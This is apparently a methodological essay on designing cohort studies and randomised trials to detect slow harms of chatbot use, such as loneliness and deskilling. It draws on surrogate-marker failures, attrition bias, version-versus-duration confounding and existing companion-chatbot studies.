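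The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that drugs can improve a sensible marker and still increase deaths. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were unusually likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, and many thought a trial would be unethical because they thought the drugs obviously worked, according to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). CAST compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide had died, more than double the death rate in the placebo group, where 26 of 743 had died.

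International drug guidelines, which *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* summarises, consider three kinds of evidence for a marker:

- a plausible mechanism links the marker to the late outcome;
- the marker predicts the outcome in individuals;
- in trials, the effects of treatment on the marker correspond to its effects on the outcome.

Extra heartbeats predicted death in individuals, and a plausible mechanism linked the two, but they failed as a surrogate for death in the trial. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, this is a fairly common way for markers to fail.

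To check the correspondence, researchers need many trials that measured both the marker and the late outcome. They plot one point per trial and fit a line:

Effect on late outcome = a + b × effect on marker

The closer the points lie to the line, the better the marker. The line also gives the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the marker that reliably predicts some effect on the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) recommends using this threshold to set a trial's sample size. The paper also cites a review of cancer trials in which treatment effects on the marker correlated strongly (at least 0.85) with effects on survival for only 23% of markers.

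The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989. Once researchers know a person's marker, knowing which treatment the person received should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

The heart drugs failed this test because they harmed patients in some way that the count of extra beats did not reflect. A chatbot could also harm people in a way that a study's chosen measure does not reflect. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that agreeable chatbots make human relationships feel more effortful and less satisfying. Someone affected this way might see friends as often as before but enjoy it less, so a study that counted only hours with other people would miss the harm.

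Dependence is also a doubtful marker, because the "satisfied dependents" among companion users reported less loneliness, and people can come to want a product more while liking it less. Loss of unaided skill is partly a harm in itself, though its consequences may come later. Users' immediate satisfaction is probably the weakest marker. Denton and colleagues point out that recommender systems, which choose what people see online, were optimized first for clicks and later for long-term retention, and that neither reliably reflected users' well-being.

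There do not yet seem to be enough long chatbot trials to fit the line for any of these markers. Until there are, a worsening marker is a good reason to follow people for longer, but an unchanged one is weak evidence of safety. Even a marker proven for one chatbot version may not be reliable for a very different one. Manyara and colleagues describe an analysis of 123 trials in which lower blood pressure predicted less heart disease, but the strength of the link varied between drug classes.

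### Scales that change their meaning

A loneliness questionnaire might include a question about how often people have someone to talk to. Nearly everyone answering in 2022 would have thought of a person, but in 2028 some may count a chatbot and appear less lonely, even though their friendships are the same. Questions about dependence could have the opposite problem and make people appear worse off than they are. Agreeing with "I would struggle to work without AI" might suggest a problem in one year but describe an ordinary office job a few years later.

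Psychologists check for this with a model of how people answer each question:

Answer = intercept + loading × true loneliness + error

The intercept is the answer expected at a fixed level of loneliness, and the loading is how much the answer changes as loneliness changes. Researchers can compare average scores between years only if both stay the same, a property called measurement invariance. If the intercept of one question in ten drifts by half a point, the average score moves by 0.05 points. On a scale with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that is 0.1 standard deviations, as large as the harm in the earlier example.

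Comparing the questions within the model can reveal that the meaning of one has drifted, but not that all of them have drifted equally. A control group helps only if its members' understanding of the questions changes at the same rate, and heavy users may start counting a chatbot as "someone" sooner than non-users. Researchers can ask about "another person, not counting AI" and include concrete questions, such as how many meals a participant ate with friends last week. When they have to change the wording, they can give the old and new versions to random halves of the sample for one round.

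A single question is quick enough to ask every week, but it is noisier than a full scale. If one question has a reliability of 0.4, a scale of eight equally good questions has a reliability of 0.84. To detect a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, a study would need about 3,900 people per group with the single question and 1,900 with all eight. The choice of measure can also change the result, as it did for loneliness in one 12-month study. A sensible compromise is to ask one question each week and use the full scale every few months.

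Friends and relatives can rate some things better than the user can. They may notice that someone has stopped going out or holds increasingly strange beliefs, but they cannot see private loneliness, and knowing about the chatbot may bias their ratings. The British data on teenagers and caregivers showed that self-reports and reports from others can disagree, so researchers should state in advance how they will use each.

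### Testing skill without AI

AI can improve a person's work while the person's own ability declines. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a higher score with AI does not by itself show that human capability has improved. A study of lost skill therefore has to test people without AI, preferably on their ordinary work.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the researchers could see how the same doctors performed without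 it.

In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In about the first three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The measurement method is a good model for studies of writing or programming, but the before-and-after comparison is weak. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below their earlier unaided rate, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues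 think the doctors had lost skill and AI made up for only part of the loss, but a change in patients could produce the same pattern.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. *Augmentation or erosion* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating in reply to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Comparison centres without AI would have made the study much stronger. If detection at those centres had fallen by four points that winter, only two points of the drop in the study would have been left to attribute to AI.

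Later studies are more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at one Japanese centre. But the doctors may have been improving with experience anyway, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI and in 30.0% after it was removed. For the six experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a lasting fall as steep as the Polish estimate. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that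 any loss may therefore be temporary.

Adenoma detection is itself a surrogate marker. Doctors who find more adenomas have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, probably because they look more thoroughly. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to a medical journal, argues that AI could break this link by drawing attention to tiny adenomas of uncertain importance. In the randomised trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, the extra adenomas found with AI were mainly tiny, and doctors found advanced ones about equally often with and without it. Essay marks could likewise stop reflecting students' reasoning if students used AI to polish their sentences but did less of the reasoning themselves.

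### How latency sets the length of follow-up

Suppose a harm appears 12 months after exposure on average, with a standard deviation of four months. A study would find about 0.3% of the eventual cases after four weeks, 7% after six months, half after a year and 93% after 18 months. If that delay begins only after six months of regular use, the study needs to run six months longer, which makes two years a reasonable minimum.

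Nobody knows how long most suspected harms from chatbots take to appear. Researchers should write down the shortest and longest delays they think plausible, take measurements across that range and follow people to the end of it. Skills might decline within months, as the Polish study suggests, while friendships may take longer to weaken. Follow-up should also continue after a company withdraws a model, because harm from the old version may appear while people are using its successor.

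Some harms build gradually instead. If a harm grew steadily to 0.2 standard deviations over two years, it would be less than 0.008 after four weeks, and a trial would need about 265,000 people per group to detect it then. At two years, about 390 per group would be enough.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues could not rule out a harm to emotional health of 0.05 standard deviations. If the harm grew by that much every four weeks for two years, it would reach 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Nothing suggests that this is happening, but the null result cannot rule it out.

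### Harms that fade, level off or reverse

Steady growth is only one possibility. The table gives invented effects on loneliness, in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning lonelier.

| Pattern | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows steadily | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Starts late | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Levels off | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
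| Fades | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Reverses | −0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In a one-month study, the fading harm would look the worst and the reversing one would look like a benefit. The reversing pattern is plausible for companion chatbots, which may comfort people at first and gradually displace their friends. A study that measured people only at the start and at two years would miss the fading harm and any distress it caused in between. Researchers need at least three or four measurements after the start, closer together in the first months, when people are still getting used to the product.

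An effect can also seem to fade because the people it hurt most have left the study, or because participants have grown used to feeling worse and no longer report it. Comparing the early scores of those who left and those who stayed helps reveal the first problem, and counting how often participants do certain things helps with the second.

Measuring people again after they stop using AI shows whether a harm lasts. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors have regular sessions without AI, which might be enough to protect patients if doctors lose skill only while they rely on it. A loss that persisted after they stopped using AI would be a stronger reason to limit its use, especially during training.

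## Following the same people while models are replaced

A cohort study can follow people's ordinary chatbot use for the two years or more that a slow harm may take to appear. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart, between September 2024 and May 2026. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. All three found some link between social use of chatbots and feeling worse. They differ on whether the link holds over time, and their findings depend heavily on whom they enrolled and when they surveyed them.

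### Enrolling people before they start

The most useful participants have not yet begun the kind of use under study. The Character.AI cohort had none, because people could join only if they had used the service for over a month and talked with at least three of its characters. About half had used it for more than a year.

Enrolling only established users can hide harm. Suppose 1,000 people take up a companion app and it makes 200 of them lonelier. Half of those 200 quit within six months, as do 10% of the others. A researcher who enrols people at six months will draw from the 820 who remain, of whom 12% were harmed, compared with 20% of the original group. The harmed users who remain will already be lonelier when they answer the first survey. If their loneliness has levelled off by then, it will be the same at the next survey, and the researcher will find no harm. Adjusting for well-being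 at the first survey, as the Character.AI study did, cannot detect harm that occurred before that survey.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Someone who uses a companion app to get through a divorce may stop using it once they feel better, leaving the users who are still unhappy. Researchers can't tell which has happened unless they measured people before they first used the app.

Researchers who study medicines deal with this by enrolling people before their first dose, which they call a new-user design. Chatbot researchers can do the same by recruiting many non-users and waiting for some to start. If 10% of 5,000 non-users take up a companion app within a year, the researchers will have 500 new users whose loneliness they measured beforehand, and 4,500 people to compare them with. Folk and Dunn's study came closer to this design than the Character.AI study did. At any one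 wave, only 26% to 30% of their participants had used chatbots for social purposes (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

A cohort also needs light users, including people who only want help with work. In the Character.AI cohort, people who used the service more intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after adjusting for their initial companionship use. A study that recruited only people looking for an AI friend would miss people who gradually come to use AI for companionship.

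Non-users are getting harder to find. *Living with AI Companions* cites a national survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. The remaining quarter may have strict parents, no phone of their own or a busy social life, and any of these could affect loneliness. If so, a difference in loneliness between users and non-users would reflect these circumstances more than the effects of chatbots.

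One solution is to define non-use more narrowly. A teenager who uses AI for homework but not for company is a better comparison for a companion user than one who avoids AI altogether. Researchers can also compare people who start this year with similar people who start next year, or enrol children too young to have started. They should ask the remaining non-users why they don't use AI. If almost everyone in an age group uses it, a cohort study can no longer estimate the effect of use compared with no use for that group, and should compare amounts or kinds of use instead.

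### Entry groups, waves and questions

If everyone in a cohort starts using chatbots in the same month, they all use roughly the same versions in the same order. A better design enrols a new group each year, perhaps 2,000 people in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and follows all of them to 2031, so that in any given year the study has people with different lengths of use. Later recruits also replace some of the people who drop out and keep the sample closer to the current population. Answering the same questionnaire repeatedly may change how people answer. Comparing new recruits with long-standing participants who have similar habits gives some idea of the size of this effect.

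Yearly waves of data collection suit long measurements, such as full loneliness scales, tests of skill without AI and donations of chat histories. But a model can arrive and disappear between two waves, so researchers can add short bursts of weekly or daily questions around a release, say from two weeks before it until six weeks after. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* likewise recommends assessing young users often enough to catch changes in each person's risk and chatbot use. It also recommends recording whether participants get treatment, because using a chatbot may delay their search for professional help.

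Companies often announce a model's retirement in advance but release new models with little warning. A study could ask a different random quarter of its participants each month to answer questions weekly, so that it has measurements from before a surprise release. With 4,000 participants, 1,000 would be answering at any time, and each person would do so for about three months a year.

The questionnaire should have a core that stays the same for the whole study and a module that changes. The core might cover loneliness, time with other people, how well people do tasks unaided, and total AI use. The module can ask about whatever products and features people have that year.

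A large American study of child development shows how easily a study's core questions can change. ABCD Study's *Novel Technologies* lists the changes to its questions about screen use. The first questionnaires offered seven answers, from no time to four hours or more, but from the second year the study asked for hours and minutes. The study added streaming to a question about television and films, and a later question combined them with YouTube. From the fifth year, the question about texting covered only weekends. Each change made sense at the time, but a rise in viewing between two waves could now come from the change in wording.

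The Character.AI study had a similar problem. In the first survey, people chose one main reason for using the service, such as companionship or entertainment. Many had several reasons, so the second survey asked them to rate each one separately. The new question was better, but its answers can't be compared with the earlier ones to measure change. Asking the old question alongside the new one would have solved this. Both surveys also included an open question about people's relationship with the chatbots, and software was used to sort the answers. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

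### What attrition costs

The Character.AI study began with 1,182 people and kept 439, or 37.1%, over about a year. At that yearly rate, a three-year study would keep 5.1% (0.371³) of those who joined, so it would have to enrol about 19,600 people to end with 1,000. A study that kept 80% a year would need only about 1,950. The Character.AI study paid participants $4 for the first survey, and at that price the extra 17,650 recruits would cost about $70,600 in payments alone. The smaller study could spend the same money on keeping its participants, which comes to about $36 each.

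Few of the 743 people lost seem to have refused to take the second survey. The researchers had recruited participants through the website Prolific and had no other way to reach them. By the time of the second survey, 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active there, which accounts for about 704 of those lost. Of the roughly 478 who were still active, about 92% came back. A study that gets consent to keep email addresses and phone numbers could therefore retain many more people, although it would have to protect the identities of those who have confided in a chatbot. Folk and Dunn also lost many participants, with 979 of 2,149 (46%) completing all four surveys, according to Hedrih.

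Dropout from the Character.AI study was not random, so it did more than shrink the sample. The odds of returning for the second survey fell by about 37% for each standard deviation of heavier use and by about 27% for each standard deviation of higher well-being. The second survey therefore had too few heavy users and too few people with high well-being.

The study's averages are misleading because happier people were less likely to return for the second survey. Between the two surveys, average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 out of 7, and the sense of belonging fell from 4.50 to 3.82. But the first averages cover all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, so the averages could have fallen even if nobody had changed.

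Attrition can also create a link between use and distress. If contented heavy users get bored of the surveys while unhappy heavy users keep answering, heavy use will look worse for people than it is. The Character.AI study tried to account for this with a Heckman correction, which first predicted each person's chance of returning after the first survey, then added a term based on that prediction to the main models. The correction is most convincing when it includes a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate link with their later well-being. The best candidate was how much work people had already done on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. But the correction will be inaccurate if spending their days on online surveys makes people lonelier.

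Weighting is a simpler alternative. If people with a certain history had a one-in-two chance of returning, each one who returned counts twice. Neither method can correct for causes of leaving that nobody measured, such as a breakdown after the first survey. Researchers can check for these by choosing 100 of the missing people at random, phoning them, and offering a higher payment.

People who give up chatbots should stay in the study, because any harm to them may appear later or fade. The Character.AI study kept 108 people who had stopped and recorded their later use as zero. It describes them in one place as having stopped using Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. If any of them had moved to ChatGPT or Replika, recording zero exposure would be wrong. Dropping all 108 did not change the overall pattern of results.

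### Separating length of use from the version

Length of use equals the current date minus the starting date, and the current date mostly determines which version people use. If people who started using a chatbot in January 2027 are lonelier in January 2029, the cause could be two years of accumulated use, the versions available in 2029, or something about this group. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem in separating the effects of age, date and year of birth.

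The table gives invented average loneliness scores for three entry groups, measured from an arbitrary zero.

| Started in | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2028 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 2029 | – | – | 0 |

These scores could come from a harm that builds up, with each year of use adding one point. They would be exactly the same if accumulated use had no effect, but each year's versions made all their users one point lonelier than the previous year's did, and each new entry group was naturally one point less lonely than the one before.

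The algebra shows why. Suppose loneliness changes in a straight line with all three:

Loneliness = α × length of use + β × date + γ × starting date

Replacing length of use with date minus starting date gives:

Loneliness = (α + β) × date + (γ − α) × starting date

The data can determine only the two sums in brackets. In the table, α + β is 1 and γ − α is −1. The values α = 1, β = 0, γ = 0 fit perfectly, and so do α = 0, β = 1, γ = −1. More participants would not help distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same score in every cell.

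Measuring people before they start can separate the two explanations. If accumulated use is the cause, the people who started in 2028 would have scored 0 just before starting and 0 just after. If that year's versions are the cause, they would have scored −1 before and risen to 0 as soon as they began using those versions. This test works only if the versions affect people quickly. The study would also need to measure non-users over the same period, to account for anything else that made people lonelier in 2028.

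Researchers can also compare people who have used AI for the same length of time but are using different versions on the same date. Versions differ because free and paying users often have different models, companies release updates in stages, and some people use Claude while others use ChatGPT. The comparison has to account for why each person had that version, since paying users, for example, may be richer.

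Cumulative exposure also varies with how much people use a chatbot. Of two people who started on the same day, one may have spent 50 hours with it and the other 500. But loneliness may be why the second person used it so much more.

The effects of a model version are easier to separate from those of accumulated use when the model changes suddenly than when it changes steadily. If a company releases a very affectionate version in March and withdraws it in June, users' exposure to that behaviour rises and then falls, while their accumulated use can only rise. If loneliness rose and fell with the version in both new and old users, that would suggest the version was responsible. A harm that takes a year to appear would blur this pattern. The clearest way to separate the two effects would then be a trial with a bridging arm, in which some participants stay on the old version.

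Without this variation, researchers have to assume that one of the three effects is zero, usually the entry group's, and should state that assumption. They can still report α + β, how much loneliness changes in a year for people who keep using chatbots while companies update them.

The Character.AI study's first survey ran from September 2024 to September 2025, so the first participants had finished or nearly finished a year's follow-up when the last ones joined. This overlap was accidental, but with a record of model versions, the researchers could have compared people who had used the service for the same length of time but with different models. They had no access to Character.AI's model updates, moderation policies or design changes, so they could not say whether any of these had affected their results.

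### Use and distress that cause each other

The dispute over whether social media use or unhappiness comes first has already begun to recur with chatbots. Folk and Dunn found evidence for both directions. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased such use tended to feel more isolated four months after that.

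The second finding depended on the measure. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question and social connection with a broader scale. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection reflects a fairly stable view of oneself, which she would not expect a chatbot to change, while feelings of isolation change more easily.

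That is plausible, and a slow harm might well take more than a year to appear in the stable measure, but this explanation was offered after seeing the results. The study tested two measures in two directions and found three of the four possible links. The missing link was one of the two that would have supported harm. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. A study of a new cohort could provide stronger evidence if the researchers named their main measure in advance.

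Models of within-person effects are the usual way to study two things that may cause each other. A simple one has two equations:

Loneliness now = own average + a × (last loneliness − own average) + b × (last use − own average use) + error

Use now = own average use + c × (last use − own average use) + d × (last loneliness − own average) + error

The number b shows whether people who used a chatbot more than usual are lonelier than usual at the next survey, and d shows whether people who were lonelier than usual go on to use it more. Older versions of this model, called cross-lagged panel models, leave out the personal averages, so lasting differences between people can look like effects of use.

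Estimating both numbers well takes at least three survey waves, and preferably more. The result also depends on the time between waves. Surveys four months apart suit a harm that takes a few months to appear, but they may miss one that takes a year or an effect that is gone within a week.

More seriously, these models can miss slow harms from steady use. If a woman talks to a companion for an hour every evening throughout a study, her use never departs from its average, so her data don't help estimate b, however much the habit isolates her. If her loneliness rises steadily, subtracting her average can also remove part of the harm. Within-person models are best at detecting effects that follow changes in use. To find harm from a constant habit, researchers need to compare people who took it up with similar people who did not.

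With only two surveys, *Living with AI Companions* could not estimate such a model. It traced a path from use at the first survey, through use at the second, to well-being at the second. For intensity of use, the standardised coefficients for the two steps were 0.42 and −0.08, and multiplying them gives an indirect effect of about −0.03. The indirect effect was −0.02 both for disclosing personal matters and for companionship as people described it in their own words. For companionship as people's stated purpose, it was −0.01, which could be due to chance. Use at the first survey had no detectable direct link with later well-being.

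A second set of statistical models also included time spent with other people. People who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The indirect effects along this path were all about −0.02.

These numbers are very small, and the direction of causation is uncertain. The study measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so people may have used chatbots more because they felt worse. The researchers tried to allow for this by simulating measures of use between the two surveys, each a mixture of the first and second with random noise added. The link between use and well-being stayed negative in every version, but it weakened as the first survey was given more weight. Either a short-lived harm from recent use or unhappy people turning to chatbots would produce that pattern. A real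 survey at six months could have helped to distinguish the two.

The evidence that chatbots displaced time with other people is weaker still, because the study measured that time only in the second survey. Someone who spent little time with people in 2025 may have spent just as little in 2024. To show displacement, a study has to measure time with others in every survey and find that it falls after chatbot use rises.

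The Japanese study shows how a single survey can mislead. At one point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier, which in turn was linked to lower well-being. The researchers did not find this link when they looked at change over six months. They suggest that the effects may be short-term, but the explanation may instead be that lonelier people ask ChatGPT for advice more often. Programming with ChatGPT was linked to falling well-being over time, but not through loneliness. This result may be chance, since the study examined at least seven kinds of use, or it may reflect the jobs of people who program. Six months is also too short to rule out a harm that starts late.

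| Cohort | People at the start | Surveys | How it described AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Living with AI Companions* | 1,182 established users | Two, about a year apart | Intensity, companionship and self-disclosure on Character.AI |
| Folk and Dunn | More than 2,000 adults | Four, four months apart | How often people used chatbots for social purposes |
| *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* | 3,533 adults | Over six months | Use of ChatGPT for different purposes |

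None of these descriptions identifies a version, so the results are best read as averages over whatever products and models people used. If a new cohort showed no link between chatbots and isolation, nobody could tell from these descriptions whether the models had improved or the earlier result had been wrong.

### Weighting a history of use

Loneliness is hard to adjust for in a long study. Loneliness in June may lead someone to use a chatbot more in July, and it also predicts loneliness the next year, so ignoring it leaves the results confounded. But if chatbot use in spring caused some of that loneliness, adjusting for it removes part of the harm from the estimate. This problem is called time-varying confounding, and ordinary regression cannot handle it properly.

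Weighting can do this. At each wave, researchers estimate the probability that each person would use a chatbot as much as they did, given their loneliness, earlier use and other circumstances. They then weight each person by one divided by that probability. The table shows 200 invented people who have used a companion app for six months.

| At six months | Afterwards | People | Severely lonely a year later | Weight |
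|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | Keep using it | 80 | 50% | 1.25 |
| Lonely | Stop | 20 | 40% | 5 |
| Not lonely | Keep using it | 40 | 20% | 2.5 |
| Not lonely | Stop | 60 | 10% | 1.67 |

Without weights, 40% of those who keep using the app are severely lonely a year later, compared with 17.5% of those who stop, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. With weights, each row counts as 100 people, so loneliness at six months no longer predicts who keeps using the app. The figures become 35% and 25%, which leaves a gap of 10 points and means the other 12.5 points were due to confounding.

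In this small example, comparing lonely people with other lonely people would give the same 10 points. Weighting is needed to study the whole period, including the first six months, because it removes the influence of loneliness on later use without removing the loneliness that earlier use caused. Researchers multiply the weights from successive waves, then use a marginal structural model to compare whole histories of use.

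Multiplying the weights can let a handful of people determine the result. Someone who had only a 20% chance of doing what they did at each of three waves gets a weight of 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. Researchers usually limit the largest weights, and they should show how much the result depends on the limit. The method also assumes that researchers have measured every important factor that affects both use and loneliness, such as a divorce.

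### Imitating a trial

Many errors in cohort studies come from comparing groups that no trial would form. One example is comparing people who used a companion app for a year with people who used it for less. Anyone who quit in distress after three months falls into the short-use group, so a year of use looks safer than it is. A trial would avoid this by assigning everyone to a group on the first day, before anyone knew who would quit.

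In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol for the trial they would like to run and then follow it as closely as they can with cohort data. Kuehne, Hallsson and colleagues (2023) explain the method in *Vergleich der Effektivität von multiplen dynamischen Behandlungsstrategien unter Nutzung der Target-Trial-Emulierung*, using the question of how far an HIV patient's count of CD4 immune cells should fall before treatment starts. The possible strategies are rules such as "start when the count first drops below 500" or "below 350". Only patients with counts of at least 500 are eligible, because every strategy is still open to them.

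The researchers copy each patient's record into every strategy and stop following a copy when the patient breaks that strategy's rule. For example, a patient who starts treatment at a count of 489 has kept to the rule to start below 500 but broken the rule to start below 350. Patients who break a rule may be sicker than those who keep to it, so the researchers give more weight to similar patients whose copies remain.

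For companion apps, the protocol could admit adults who have never used one and compare three strategies: start within three months and continue for a year, start but stop if loneliness rises by five points, and do not start at all. The second is close to advice a doctor might give. In the first month, someone who has not yet started is following all three strategies, so their data count towards each one until their behaviour rules that strategy out. Kuehne and colleagues describe an HIV study that similarly gave patients three months to begin treatment.

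A chatbot protocol also needs a rule about model versions. Many participants will have followed the rule "use the product through whatever updates the company makes," but nobody could have followed "use GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT for a year," because OpenAI withdrew the model too soon. If researchers write the rule down first, they can spot an impossible one before spending money on the analysis.

Emulation cannot make up for missing information. Kuehne and colleagues recommend drawing a causal diagram first, and note that leaving out an arrow can be a very strong assumption. Leaving out the arrow from job loss to chatbot use, for instance, means assuming that losing a job never leads anyone to use a chatbot more. The method prevents some mistakes in timing and comparison, but its accuracy depends on how well the records show why people started and stopped using a chatbot.

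### Adding AI to existing cohorts

Cohort studies that began before ChatGPT have years of measurements from before their participants used it, which no new study can obtain. The ABCD Study enrolled American children aged nine and ten between 2016 and 2018. If it now recorded their chatbot use, researchers could compare teenagers whose loneliness had been at the same level, and changing in the same way, before any of them used chatbots.

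The study's published list of screen questions for young people covers up to the seventh year and has no question about AI. The study has also collected phone records for three weeks at a time. On Android phones, software checked every 15 minutes which apps the participant had opened. The summary figures group apps into categories chosen by the apps' makers, such as social, gaming and productivity, so time with a chatbot could be counted as productivity. Researchers may be able to separate chatbot time using the more detailed files. For iPhones, the released data cover typing and when the screen was on, but not yet time in each app.

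A new British birth cohort study has the advantage of starting before its members have used AI. NatCen's *Generation New Era* will follow 30,000 babies born in 2026 and their families, with a first interview when the babies are nine or ten months old and others every few years. NatCen says the findings will reflect the rise of AI, among other changes, but does not name specific questions. Researchers will be able to compare these children with earlier British cohorts, who grew up without chatbots.

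The babies' parents already have access to chatbots, so the first interviews could record how the parents use them, including for advice about the baby. Interviews every few years will be too far apart to track changes between model versions. To fill the gaps, the study could ask a random subset of families to complete a short online survey every few months and, with separate consent, to share an export of their chat histories. As the children grow up, the most important date to record will be when each child first uses a chatbot for company. Parents asked about this five years later may have forgotten the date or never have known it.

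## Randomised trials of AI use and of abstaining from it

Randomised trials deal with confounding better than cohort studies because researchers randomly assign who uses a chatbot. In such trials, researchers have given people chatbots, varied how a chatbot behaves, and taken chatbots away from existing users.

| Design | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Giving people a chatbot | What happens to people who start using it, or use it more? | What happens to people who have used it for years? |
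| Varying its behaviour | Does one kind of chatbot affect people differently from another? | Is either kind better or worse than no chatbot? |
| Taking it away | What happens to current users when they stop? | Did past use do harm that stopping cannot undo? |

### Giving people a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

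A trial this small could easily miss a harm that matters. With 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, but only about a 10% chance of detecting one of 0.1.

The word games filled the same ten minutes as Replika, so the trial measured only what talking to a companion does beyond taking up time. If companions isolate people mainly by using up their evenings, word games would do the same harm and the comparison would not detect it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also reports that, four weeks after the trial, the games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

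Guingrich and Graziano found a clearer pattern within the Replika group, where people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, usually for the better. The trial did not randomise how humanlike people found Replika, so this finding is observational. People who saw the word games as more humanlike also tended to report larger effects.

The conclusions people draw from a trial can depend on what the chatbot is compared with. In one trial, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). A company could cite the comparison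 with the journal as a sign that its product is harmless, even though critics could use the comparison with texting a student to argue that it is a poor substitute for a person.

The comparison group can also keep using AI. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), a five-week study run largely by Microsoft, asked one group to use AI as usual. The other group talked to an assigned chatbot (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi) about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day. The study therefore measures the effect of adding emotional conversations to ordinary use.

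Attachment to AI rose by 61% in the group with assigned chatbots and by 28% in the group using AI as usual, a difference of 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 64). There was no detectable difference in dependence. The attachment result is fragile because it was one of 20 outcomes, and about one in 20 would reach the 5% significance level by chance. The groups also answered slightly different questions, since one rated an assigned chatbot and the other rated AI in general.

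Only 149 people finished the Microsoft study, and about 25% dropped out. The researchers paid people for each part they completed, whether or not they continued, and think this may have increased dropout. The Replika trial paid weekly bonuses for regular participation, and 15% of its participants dropped out.

### Varying the chatbot's behaviour

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which all 981 participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups of about 109 people.

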